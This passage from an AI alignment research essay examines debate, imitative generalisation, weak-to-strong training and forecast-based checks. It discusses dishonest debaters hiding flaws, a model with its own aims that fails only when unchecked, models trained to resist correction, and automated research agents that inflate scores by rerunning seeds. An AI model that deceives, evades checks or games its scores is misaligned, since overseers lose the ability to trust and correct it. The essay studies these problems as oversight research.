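Experiments with human debaters had already given reason to doubt that debaters can always find a simple counterargument. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described debates about physics problems, judged by people who knew less physics than the debaters. Dishonest debaters could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither side could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem, and as far as they could tell, someone could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying.

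Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known not to be prime but that nobody is known to have factored. A dishonest debater arguing that it is prime picks a number *X* and claims that there is no factor below *X* and none above it. The honest debater can prove that one of the claims is false, but saying which one requires knowing whether a factor lies below or above *X*, and anyone who could work that out repeatedly could factor the number. A short rebuttal exists, because a judge could check a factor with one division, but the debaters can't find it. So proving that every misleading argument has a short rebuttal would not be enough unless an honest debater could also find the rebuttal with reasonable effort.

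A more general method uses only logic. To defend a false claim *C*, the debater picks a claim *B* that nobody can settle, and asserts both "*B* implies *C*" and "if *B* implies *C*, then *C*", which together imply *C*. Exactly one of the two is false, and which one depends on whether *B* is true. The debater then defends each of them in the same way, using a new unsettled claim each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false.

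Each of the 1,024 statements has a 99.9% chance of being true. If they were independent, the probability that all of them are true would be 37%, but here it is zero. A dishonest debater can produce this form of the conjunction problem on demand.

Honest arguments can look much the same to a judge. Barnes and Christiano laid out one honest argument in which less than half of the tree had about 30 steps, and the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favour the right side. They concluded that a judge can trust a long argument only if random checks would find a flaw, or if the argument would survive a few flaws. For knowledge that comes from patterns in data, they suggested looking at learning the prior instead. But if people need a debate to judge a large *z*, learning the prior has the same problem.

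Debaters often can't write out every step of an argument in full, which would keep them from hiding flaws in the steps they skip. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that a chain of reasoning that is short for an AI can become too long for it to feasibly produce once it is broken into steps a person can judge.

### Winning without finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side doesn't need a rebuttal. One AI, the prover, answers a question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. If the estimator's new probabilities disagree with the old one in that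 direction, the prover earns a reward proportional to the disagreement. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the new probabilities.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither it nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover can only pick at random, so it will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If it hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01, and so does the reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward low without using much more computation.

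An honest prover can win only if its argument is stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, where ρ is a modest number. One example is the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective, in a case where two thirds of them do. Overturning the majority requires reversing a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4.

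The claim that everything in *z* is true does much worse. If exactly one of 1,000 statements is false and it could be any of them, each has only a 0.1% chance of being false, but the conclusion is certainly false. So ρ is 1,000, the highest value possible with 1,000 statements. Splitting *z* in half repeatedly doesn't help. Each split has a ρ of 2, and the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows by a factor of ρ each round. Over ten rounds that comes to a factor of 1,024, so the developers might as well have people check every statement.

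The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which makes it less useful but not less safe. For example, it would reject a true *z* that depended on every one of its statements. Developers could ask a less strict question, such as whether at least 95% of the statements are true. If 99% of them are, ρ falls to about 25. But the 5% allowed to be false could include "if there is snow in the picture, it is a husky", which is the kind of statement the prior is meant to exclude.

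The theorem has other limits. An earlier version contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the authors found and corrected in the July 2026 version. The proof constructs the estimator by a procedure that nobody could run, because each step needs the true answers. It therefore shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training would find one. The guarantee covers only average performance over many questions, and the computation the estimator needs grows at least eightfold with each subclaim added to a round. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a computer proof checker for delicate arguments such as mathematical proofs, and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. That could help with the mathematical parts of *z*, but few statements about rivers or huskies are mathematical.

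A better protocol may not remove the restriction. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li (2026) presents an improved protocol for the same class of problems and proves that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box that answers queries can beat it on any instance. The proof links stability to a standard measure of how easily small changes to the inputs of a yes-or-no function can change its output. For "everything here is true", this measure is at its maximum, so the poor result for a large *z* probably comes from the question rather than from a weakness in one protocol. Avoiding it would require using something about the content of the statements, such as a pattern of dependence that people already understand.

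### Whether people's priors are good enough

All this assumes that the human prior is worth estimating. A commenter on Barnes's post objected that people are very bad at assigning priors, even to fairly simple statements, and that this is the main reason they need science.

Barnes answered that scientists mostly collect data and measure how well theories fit it, which is what the likelihood measures. Scientists still need a prior, because infinitely many theories fit any set of data and scientists prefer the simple and elegant ones. There is also no better source of priors than the best judgment of people with AI helpers. If those people thought a network's prior was better than their own, they could adopt it, so in theory the method can't do worse than using the network's prior directly.

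The first part of the answer is convincing, but it doesn't show that human priors are good enough. A poor prior does little harm when D separates two rules, because the data soon outweigh it. But when D can't separate them, as with rainfall and restriction orders, the prior decides the outcome, and no observation will correct a mistake before somebody relies on the answer. The claim that the method can't do worse also requires people to recognise when the network's prior is better. An engineer who wrongly deferred to the network would move from odds of 99 to 1 in favour of rainfall to odds of 3 to 1 in favour of restriction orders. For a large *z*, "the best judgment of people with AI helpers" relies on amplification or debate to combine thousands of small judgments into one, which nobody yet knows how to do.

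## Labelling new cases, training the imitator and checking it

Suppose the water authority has found its *z** but still has no answers to the 40,000 questions in D*. Engineers take *z** as true and label a random 500 of the questions with probabilities. The imitator learns from these labels and answers the rest. The developers then draw more questions at random, have engineers label those too, and compare the labels with the imitator's answers.

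The engineers have to answer every question in the sample for it to stay random. If they can skip questions, they will probably skip the hard ones. If hard questions make up 5% of D*, the imitator could be wrong on about 2,000 questions of a kind that neither its training nor the checks covered.

### What a random sample guarantees

When Christiano published the proposal in 2020, a reader asked whether it only moved the problem to the imitator, which is also a neural network with a strange prior. Christiano replied that developers can draw as many random samples from D* as they want, and that networks do well in that setting. The imitator's prior still matters a little. Another reader pointed out that two networks with different architectures would give slightly different answers even after training on the same labels. But developers can measure how much each network's answers differ from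 the engineers' on D*, because they can get more labels for D*.

Suppose the imitator fails on a fraction *p* of D*. The chance that *n* random checks all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If they do, the developers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The highest failure rate they can't rule out is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

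So the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100 after 300 checks with no failures, and as high as 1 in 1,000 after 3,000, which would be 40 of the authority's questions. Those 3,000 checks need six times as many labels as the training did. A single failure among them would raise the upper limit to about 1 in 630.

The limit applies only if the developers didn't use the same checks to choose the imitator. Suppose they train 20 imitators that each fail on 1 question in 1,000, and test each one on its own 3,000 questions. Each has a 5% chance of making no errors, so there is a 64% chance that at least one makes none. If the developers pick that one, they need a new sample to find out how often it fails.

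They also have to decide what counts as a failure, because the labels are probabilities. They might allow a difference of ten percentage points. But if two engineers who have read the same *z** differ by more than that on 2% of questions, an imitator that matched one of them perfectly would fail about 60 of 3,000 checks against the other's labels. It would be fairer to test whether the imitator disagrees with the engineers more often than they disagree with each other.

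Random sampling can show that the imitator agrees with people who rely on *z**, but the accuracy of its answers still depends on *z** and on how well people apply it. If *z** understates evaporation, the engineers and the imitator will make the same mistake, and the checks will not detect it.

The guarantee also doesn't cover questions chosen to cause a failure. Christiano expected an image classifier trained this way to remain vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker has altered slightly to produce a wrong answer. Ordinary classifiers also imitate human labels and have the same weakness.

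### Failures too rare to sample

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raised a more serious objection. Suppose developers train a model on *N* human answers and then use it to answer 10*N* more questions from the same pool. The model can't tell training from use, but it could give a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10*N*) each time. If *N* is 3,000, it has about a 90% chance of giving none in training and a 63% chance of giving at least one in the 30,000 answers that follow. Checking a larger sample hardly helps, because if one of those 30,000 answers is catastrophic, people have to check 28,500 of them for a 95% chance of finding it.

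Christiano agreed that random samples put a bound only on average quality, and admitted that his remark about networks being fine had glossed over this problem. But he argued that average quality has to come first. Without something like *z**, people can't tell good answers from bad ones on D*, so they can't recognise a rare failure even when they see one. With *z**, they could use adversarial training, in which developers search for questions that make the model fail and then train it on them. Christiano hoped that some generalisation of this would deal with rare failures. Barnes similarly argued that with *z** people would have to worry only about rare or random defection, not about misleading answers to every question they couldn't check.

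Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm one failure can do. Suppose the authority checks a random 1 in 20 of the imitator's answers as they come in. On average, 19 failures will get past before a check catches one, regardless of whether the imitator fails once in a hundred answers or once in a hundred thousand. Nineteen bad forecasts might do little damage to a thirty-year plan, but even one failure is too many if the model controls the sluice gates and could flood the valley below the dam.

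Rohin Shah, who summarised the proposal for his *Alignment Newsletter*, pointed out that the imitator might have aims of its own. It could answer as people would only while that served those aims. Such a model would do better to fail when nobody was checking, so its failures wouldn't be random. Developers can make this harder by having the imitator answer every question before they draw the sample of answers to check, so that nothing in a question reveals whether its answer will be checked. This doesn't help if the model fails only in response to something that never appears in the sample, such as a date after the second dam opens, or if an answer takes effect before anyone can check it.

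Developers could check the model's activations as well as its answers. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes work at Anthropic on this approach, called white-box monitoring, which doesn't rely on the model's outputs and written reasoning. Before a model had failed even once, it could in principle find signs that the model was only pretending to cooperate, which no check of the model's answers can do.

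If a check catches a bad answer, the next step is usually more training. UK AISI's research agenda, *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, predicts that developers won't shut down a model over behaviour that is undesirable but not catastrophic, and might try to train the behaviour away while the model stays in use. The agenda lists how many examples this takes as an open problem. To study it, researchers would need models deliberately trained to resist correction, because an already cooperative model would make the behaviour look too easy to remove.

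### When the questions change

All these figures are reliable only if future questions come from the same pool as current ones. Christiano acknowledged that the pool will change in practice between training and use, and called this the normal robustness problem, meaning one that all machine learning has. For example, the authority's planners might start asking about a canal that nobody had proposed when the engineers labelled the first sample.

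Regular checks on new questions will pick up such changes, but slowly. With 100 checks a month, one month without failures is consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%, and it takes 30 such months to bring that limit down to 0.1%. If the questions change substantially every year, only the last 1,200 checks are still relevant, and the limit never falls below 0.25%. The authority could do better by running more checks whenever a new type of question appears.

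Checks against human labels won't reveal that *z** has gone out of date. If farms switch to crops that need less water, engineers who assume the old *z** will give labels that are too pessimistic, and the imitator will match them. Some true answers will eventually help to reveal the problem. For example, next summer's reservoir level can be added to D in a year, and it may lower the score of *z** enough to justify a new search. For the thirty-year questions, the authority can only hope that whatever makes *z** wrong about 2056 also makes it wrong about next summer.

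### Debate or amplification without a hypothesis

If *z** is too long to read, the engineers need AI helpers to label D*. A reader of Christiano's post worried that this would bring back the original problem, because the helpers are also networks and might have been trained on D. Christiano proposed training the helpers on D* as well, as with the likelihood model. The reader then asked why anyone would still need *z**, since those helpers could look things up in D directly.

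Barnes answered a similar question by saying that debate alone would need too much computation. Debate could match imitative generalisation only if an argument could include a branch as large as the whole dataset wherever it relied on a pattern in the data.

How much reading *z* saves depends on the number of questions. Suppose D holds a billion records and each question requires one pass through all of them. The authority's 40,000 questions would then take 40 trillion readings of a record. A search that tried 10,000 candidates for *z* would take ten trillion, and the authority could use the result for any number of further questions. But with only 100 questions, going back to the data each time would take 100 billion readings, a hundredth of what the search would need. On these assumptions, the search takes less reading once there are more questions than candidates. Christiano added that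 the helpers would have to not only read D but also learn as much from it as ordinary training does.

Barnes's claim is more obvious for amplification than for debate. In an ideal debate, the judge never sees most of the argument. Halving a billion records about 30 times leaves one, so a judge could follow a dispute about all of them down to a single record. Shah and colleagues explain that this works because the debaters take the whole tree of possible arguments into account when they choose what to say. The debaters therefore have to know what the billion records imply and be able to defend each step. Obfuscated arguments are a problem for this requirement. So Barnes is probably right that debate alone would struggle, but she gave no proof, and a large *z** would itself need something like debate to be usable.

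In their 2025 survey of safety methods at Google DeepMind, Shah and colleagues discuss imitative generalisation under the heading "Sidestepping improving human oversight". They group it with weak-to-strong generalisation, in which developers accept flawed labels and rely on the model to generalise well from them, and with attempts to find out, without labels, what a model knows. They plan to focus on debate because they are more hopeful about improving the training signal than about understanding and controlling generalisation well enough to rely on it.

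That grouping doesn't fit imitative generalisation very well. *z** is meant to improve human oversight by giving supervisors knowledge they lacked, and people make the step from D to D* themselves. The doubts about generalisation do apply when *z** is an annotated network, because its detectors have to work on D*. Shah and colleagues also recognise the gap that *z** is supposed to fill, since they want oversight methods to account for statistical correlations that nobody can put into words.

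The debate experiments they summarise also give only modest support for preferring debate. Arnesen and colleagues found in 2024 that training models to debate raised a judge's accuracy on a reading test by about 4%. Kenton and colleagues found the same year that when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not significantly beat asking the judge, a weaker language model, for the answer directly.

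### Letting the network extend weak labels

Weak-to-strong generalisation relies on the network to generalise from D to D*. Its supporters argue that a strong model may already understand a task better than the people who label it, so even poor labels may be enough to show it which task those people mean.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with small models in place of people. They trained a weak model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a strong model, the student, on those labels. They also trained a copy of the strong model on correct labels to see how well it could do, which they called the ceiling. Their measure of success was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

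$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the weak model gets 60% right, the ceiling is 80% and the student gets 70%, the PGR is 0.5.

With labels from a GPT-2-level model, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on standard language tasks. Adding a training term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. The results were much worse for reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot responses people will prefer. This was discouraging because developers use reward models to train chatbots on human judgments. No method worked consistently on every task.

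Burns and colleagues named two ways in which their test was probably too easy. Future models will be good at predicting human mistakes, so they may learn to copy their supervisors' errors, as a human simulator does, more easily than these students did. The students were also trained on a lot of text by people who could do the tasks well. Nobody has written comparable text showing superhuman skill, so superhuman knowledge may be harder to draw out of a model.

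An ideal imitator reproduces mistakes in the labels, while an ideal student corrects them. Suppose the engineers' labels are right 70% of the time, the ceiling is 90%, and a student recovers half the gap. The student is then right 80% of the time, so it must disagree with the engineers on at least 10% of questions. A random check counts each of those disagreements as a failure, and the engineers can't tell a correction from a new mistake. Burns and colleagues could tell because they had kept the correct labels. Nobody has correct labels for D*, so the guarantee of 3/*n* doesn't apply to a student that improves on its supervisors.

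Some researchers have tried to do without human labels. UK AISI describes a 2025 method by Jiaxin Wen and others that trains a model to give answers that predict and don't contradict one another. Models trained this way nearly matched models trained with supervision. The evidence so far is from short problems in which each question has obvious variants. UK AISI also notes that nobody knows whether checking a fixed number of questions for consistency is enough to make all of a model's answers consistent. A model could also be consistent but wrong, like someone who identifies every husky by the snow and so rarely contradicts themselves. Shah and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Farquhar and others, who showed that arbitrary features could satisfy the objective of an earlier consistency method as well as the truth could. In practice, that method picked out whatever feature was most prominent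 in the data.

### Weak-to-strong results in 2026

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported a far higher score than the 2023 experiments. A model with half a billion parameters supervised one with four billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chat responses was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as independent researchers that shared their findings, then reached 0.97 in five days. This took 800 hours of combined work and cost about $18,000.

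One of the methods that Claude found, with a PGR of 0.78, is almost a mirror image of imitative generalisation. It treats each weak label as unreliable evidence, takes the strong model's own prediction as the prior, and combines the two by Bayes' rule. Suppose the strong model gives an 80% probability that response A is better, but the weak model prefers B and is right about 70% of such cases. The probability that A is better is then

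$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

so the method overrules the weak label. Here the network's prior corrects its supervisor, not the other way round. That works well when the network knows more about the question, but it would make things worse in the case of the two reservoir rules, where the engineer had the better prior.

The 0.97 is weaker evidence about D* than it seems. The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a PGR calculated from those labels. Nobody can calculate that score for questions without known answers. For D*, it matters whether a method that works on one task also works on another where nobody can tune it against the correct labels.

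Wen and colleagues tested this with two of the methods, allowing some tuning of the settings but no changes to the methods. The best one carried over to checking mathematics and computer code. The other carried over to mathematics but failed on code, where the strong model's own predictions were much weaker. The researchers also tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they failed to draw out the model's preferences properly, because they had only asked it to choose A or B in a single token.

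The agents also found shortcuts much like the snow rule. On the mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. On the coding task, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models tended to be right. They also reran methods with different random seeds and kept the lucky results, the same mistake as choosing among 20 imitators by their test scores. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was as strict as around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

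Other alignment training from 2026 has generalised better, at least where researchers could measure the failure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because public benchmarks could score them. They contrast such problems with tasks like eliciting what a model knows, where flawed human judgment could miss an automated researcher's mistakes.

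In December 2026, Lindsey gave a less favourable account of everyday practice at Anthropic, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general remark rather than a measurement, but it agrees with two findings. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on test-like dilemmas did not carry over to broader audits, and Li and colleagues found that identical final training can leave models with different values. How well networks generalise therefore still varies a great deal from case to case, and developers who rely on a network to extend their labels to D* will have no score with which to detect failures.

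## Training and checking on features that people can forecast

Developers who rely on a network to extend labels to D* need some standard for its answers that doesn't come from the network. People can supply one by forecasting coarse features of the answers, which takes three steps:

1. The developers choose features φ(*y*), such as whether the reservoir level falls, or whether the figures for inflow, outflow and storage add up.
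2. For each question in a sample, people write down how likely each value of each feature is, before they see the output.
3. The developers train the model until the features appear as often as people forecast, or they leave the model as it is and flag outputs that miss the forecasts.

It matters that the engineer makes the forecast before reading the model's report, because a fluent report of a rise to 85% may persuade them that a rise was likely all along. A human simulator relies on its output being convincing, and a forecast written in advance can't depend on how convincing the output is.

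For training, people should forecast what a sound answer would look like, which may differ from what the model will produce. If the engineers know that the model exaggerates droughts and allow for this in their forecasts, training on those forecasts will preserve the exaggeration. For checking, a forecast of the model's usual behaviour can also be useful, because people then have reason to look more closely when the model departs from it.

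This method combines several lines of work, and no single paper seems to have founded it. The mathematics comes from statistics and from older research on training with few labels. In AI safety, a similar method appears in a comment on *Unexploitable search*, a UK AISI post about how a model might misuse the details that a reward leaves open. The commenter suggested rewarding models directly on metrics that correlate with harmless outputs and narrow the range of possible outputs.

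### From whole answers to coarse features

The link to imitative generalisation is a derivation, and Christiano's and Barnes's accounts do not include it. It replaces the probability of the whole answer in their formula with the probability of its coarse feature:

$$z^*_\varphi = \arg\max_z \Big[\log \mathrm{Prior}(z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log P(\varphi(y)\mid x,z)\Big]$$

Since *y* determines φ(*y*), the original likelihood splits into two parts:

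$$\log P(y\mid x,z) = \log P(\varphi(y)\mid x,z) + \log P(y\mid \varphi(y),x,z)$$

Suppose the reservoir fell from 70% to 62% in 1995. People who rely on *z* assign a probability of 0.8 to a fall and, if there is a fall, 0.05 to a level of 62%, so the whole answer has a probability of 0.04. The logarithm of 0.04 is −3.22, the sum of −0.22 for the direction and −3.00 for the exact level, and the new formula keeps only the term for the direction.

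A *z* that only has to predict directions can be much shorter than one that has to predict levels, so it is easier to find and to read. But the search can no longer distinguish two hypotheses that predict directions equally well, even if one is far better at levels. If φ(*y*) is the same for every answer, the data have no effect and *z** is whatever people found most plausible at the start. If φ(*y*) is the whole answer, this is the original method. Coarse features also don't help the search choose between the two reservoir rules, because rainfall and restriction orders predict the same falls.

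If people can forecast a feature from what they already know, the developers don't need *z* and can skip the search for it. They still need the second part of the likelihood, the probability of the details given the feature, and usually take it from the network's own estimate.

### The nearest model with the forecast rate

Suppose the developers sample many answers to one question and find that 20% show a fall, while the engineers forecast 50%. Many models would match the forecast, including one that always gives one of two stock answers. An expectation constraint fixes the average value of a feature. Among the models that satisfy it, the standard choice is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model.

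Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, applied this rule to language models. They used an older theorem, which shows that if any distribution satisfies the constraints, exactly one of those that do is nearest to the original. For a single feature with a forecast strictly between 0 and 1, the theorem gives

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\lambda\varphi(y)}}{Z}$$

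Here *p*₀ is the original model, φ(*y*) is 1 if the output has the feature and 0 otherwise, and *Z* rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. The number λ sets how strongly the formula favours outputs with the feature.

To reach 50% from 20%, outputs with the feature need the same total weight as those without it. So 0.2*e*^λ must equal 0.8, which gives λ = ln 4, or about 1.39. After rescaling, each output with a fall is 2.5 times as likely as before, and each output without one is 0.625 times as likely. The KL divergence from the original model is

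$$0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} + 0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} \approx 0.22 \text{ nats}$$

The formula doesn't change the relative probabilities of outputs with the same feature value. If the original model assigned twice the probability to a fall to 60% as to a fall to 50%, the new one does too. The formula therefore replaces the original model's probability of a fall with people's forecast and takes everything else from the original model.

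This also explains why no other model with a 50% rate is nearer to the original. Changing the rate adds 0.22 nats to every such model's divergence from the original, and any further change among outputs with the same feature value adds more. Suppose a model reached 50% by repeating one answer that had made up 1% of the original answers with a fall. Its divergence would be 0.22 + ½ ln 100, or about 2.53 nats. Khalifa and colleagues wanted to guard against such changes because training on rewards alone often produces incoherent text that scores well.

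More confident forecasts move the model further from where it started:

| Forecast rate (original rate 20%) | λ | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.39 | 0.22 |
| 80% | 2.77 | 0.83 |
| 99% | 5.98 | 1.54 |
| 100% | Infinite | 1.61 |

When 100% of outputs must have the feature, the formula removes every output without it. Khalifa and colleagues' method can combine this sort of constraint with one that sets a lower percentage, for example by requiring every text to be about sport and half of the texts to mention a female character.

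For the water authority, an overall average would be too weak a constraint. Suppose the engineers forecast a fall with a probability of 90% in each of 50 dry valleys and 10% in each of 50 wet ones. A model that gave 10% for the dry valleys and 90% for the wet ones would have the same average of 50%. The developers therefore need a target for each question, or at least for each type of question. They can train an imitator on the engineers' forecasts for a random sample of D* and use it to supply targets for the rest. This imitator has to predict only a few probabilities per question.

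### Training towards the forecasts

Developers can estimate λ from a sample. If 200 of 1,000 outputs show a fall, giving each of those a weight of 4 makes their total weight 800, equal to the total for the rest. If there are several features, each has its own λ, and a computer adjusts them together until every feature's weighted average reaches its target.

Reweighting a sample doesn't produce a model that can answer new questions, so the developers still have to train a network to produce outputs in the new proportions. *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (Smith, Diamant and Trippe, 2025) compares two ways to do this. One turns the formula into a reward. In the worked case, the developers give a reward of 1.39 for each output that shows a fall and subtract the model's KL divergence from the original model. The best policy under this reward shows a fall exactly half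 the time. A reward of 5 would raise the rate to 97%, so developers who simply reward the expected feature can easily overshoot.

The other way doesn't require λ. It penalises the squared gap between the actual rate *r* and the forecast rate *m*, and adds the KL divergence with a weight *c*:

$$(r-m)^2 + c\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

The result always falls somewhat short of the target. In the worked case, the rate settles at about 44% if *c* is 0.1 and 49% if *c* is 0.01.

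Smith and colleagues tested both on a case much like this one. When Google's Gemma-2-9B wrote children's stories about a lawyer, only 18% had a female lawyer. Asking the model for male and female characters with equal probability reduced the imbalance across professions but left much of it. The researchers then set a target of equal numbers for each of several professions and trained one set of adjustments for all of them. The penalty method left less than a third as much imbalance as Khalifa and colleagues' method, although it moved the model further from the original. The model's average log probability per token changed by less than 0.01 nats, and the sample stories were no worse.

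The researchers also tested six professions that they had left out of training. Four became significantly more balanced and two became less balanced. This is a good reason to give the model a target for every question in D* rather than rely on the correction generalising to questions left out of training.

Training works less well on rare features. In simulations with 100 samples per training step, Smith and colleagues tried to halve the rate of an unwanted outcome. They removed 80% to 90% of the error when the outcome occurred in 1% of samples, but only about half when it occurred in 0.1%, and less for rarer outcomes. At 0.1%, the outcome appears in only about one training step in ten. The reward method also usually failed with more than 30 features, because no weighting of the sampled outputs could reach all the targets at once. The penalty method worked with up to 1,000.

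A person or a program also has to measure the features. Code can check whether figures add up, but Smith and colleagues, working with an image generator that drew too many lions, used an AI model to name the animals in its pictures. When an AI model measures the features, its mistakes become part of the training target. Training brought the six animals much closer to equal shares, but about 8% of the new images showed animals outside the requested class, and some blended several animals together. A target for animal proportions doesn't directly penalise either fault.

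### Older methods that train on expected properties

Researchers were training models on expected properties of their outputs long before large language models existed. In the late 2000s, Gideon Mann, Andrew McCallum and others developed generalised expectation criteria, which add a term to the training objective that penalises a model when its average predictions differ from what people expect. For example, people can help train a model to tell baseball articles from hockey articles by specifying that most articles containing the word "puck" are about hockey, without labelling any articles. Posterior regularisation, which Kuzman Ganchev and others set out in 2010, repeatedly finds the distribution that satisfies the constraints and is closest to the model's current predictions, then trains the model towards that distribution.

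Stewart and Ermon (2016), in *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, trained neural networks entirely on such properties. They filmed 65 throws of an object such as a pillow and trained a network to report the object's height in each frame, without giving it any heights to learn from. The height of a thrown object traces a parabola whose curvature depends only on gravity, so they penalised the network when five consecutive answers didn't fit one. On new images, its answers had a correlation of 90.1% with heights the researchers had marked by hand. A network trained on those heights reached 94.5%, and random answers would have reached about 12%.

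Here a coarse property of the answers was enough to determine nearly everything else, because few simple functions of the images produce parabolas. The next experiment needed more constraints. The researchers wanted the position of a man walking across the frame at a steady speed, so they penalised answers that didn't change at a constant rate. A network that always gives the same position avoids this penalty, because its speed is constant at zero, and without a safeguard the network always learned to do that. They added a reward for varied answers, then a restriction on their range to keep them from spreading without limit. With both in place, the correlation was 95.4%, after rescaling the answers separately for each clip.

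The water authority's check that inflow, outflow and storage add up has the same weakness, since a model can pass it by predicting that nothing will change. Stewart and Ermon could recognise the trivial solution because they could see where the man was, but nobody can yet see what the reservoir will be like in thirty years. Developers would have to anticipate trivial solutions and add features that rule them out, such as how much the forecasts vary between wet and dry scenarios.

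### Matching the activations of a reference text

In the closest recent successor, *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) used far more features, none of which people forecast. They took activations from three depths of a frozen copy of the model, which gives thousands of numbers for each text. They then trained the model until the average activations for its own continuations matched those for a reference text.

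For a single yes-or-no feature with target rate *m* and current rate *r*, their reward is 2(*m* − *r*) for an output with the feature and zero for an output without it. With a target of 50%, an output with the feature gets 0.6 when the current rate is 20%, zero at 50%, and −0.4 at 70%. The reward therefore doesn't push the model past the target, and the developers don't have to calculate λ. Each output's reward depends on the model's other outputs, so an ordinary reward that scores one answer at a time can't reproduce it.

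The researchers compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning on the reference solutions and with reinforcement learning that rewarded code for passing its tests. The scores below are for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The last column measures how badly a model predicts reference solutions it was not trained on, so lower is better.

| Training | Coding problems solved | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
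| None | 48.4% | 0.338 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 48.3% | 0.289 |
| Reinforcement learning on test results | 53.5% | 0.774 |
| Feature matching | 54.8% | 0.207 |

Feature matching did about as well as reinforcement learning without running any tests, and it avoided the damage to the model's predictions. It also generalised better to programming languages missing from the training data, where it raised the score from 50.6% to 52.4%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 46.5%.

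These results support matching averages as a training method, but they are weaker evidence about forecasts. Jelassi and colleagues had a correct reference solution for every problem, which D* lacks. They also used so many features that matching them all comes close to matching the whole text. Matching five features that engineers can name and forecast would constrain a model far less. Features from a frozen network with random weights worked only slightly worse, so the method gained little from the features' meaning.

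### When matching features is enough

Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng gave a condition in 2004 under which matching average features guarantees good results. They were studying machines that learn from an expert, such as a skilled driver, whose goals nobody has written down. Write μ for the model's average features and μ* for the averages that sound answers would have. Suppose the true value of an answer is a weighted sum of its features, *w*·φ(*y*), and the weights have a norm, or overall length, of at most 1. Then

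$$|w\cdot\mu - w\cdot\mu^*| \;\le\; \|w\|\,\|\mu-\mu^*\| \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

whenever the two sets of averages are within a distance ε of each other. If a model misses one target by 0.03 and another by 0.04, the distance is 0.05, so its average value is within 0.05 of that of sound answers. Nobody needs to know the weights, which is useful when people can say which features matter but not how much.

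People's forecasts stand in for the right averages, μ*. If the forecasts are a distance δ from μ* and the model matches them within ε, the guarantee weakens to ε + δ. Four forecasts that are each off by 0.1 give a δ of 0.2, so the accuracy of the forecasts may matter more than how closely the model matches them.

The assumption that value is a weighted sum is much more restrictive. Suppose a model should predict a severe drought in half of its reports and recommend restrictions on irrigation in half. A report is worth 1 if it does both or neither, and 0 otherwise. One model recommends restrictions exactly when it predicts a drought, and another recommends them exactly when it doesn't. Both match the two averages, so ε is zero for both, but the first model's reports are all worth 1 and the second's are all worth 0.

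The developers could repair this by adding a third feature, "predicts a drought and recommends restrictions", with a forecast of 50%. But 20 yes-or-no features form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and people would have to forecast whichever of these matter. The bound also doesn't account for value that depends on details no feature covers.

### Flagging outputs that miss

Even when people's forecasts are correct, sound outputs often won't match them. If engineers are right that 90% of sound answers have a certain feature, one sound answer in ten will lack it. This complicates checking, which otherwise looks simpler than training because the developers only have to compare each output with the forecasts.

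Suppose they make five independent forecasts of this kind for each answer, and the developers flag any answer that misses at least one. The share of good answers they flag is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

If 1 answer in 1,000 is bad and the check flags 80% of bad answers, the share of flagged answers that are bad is

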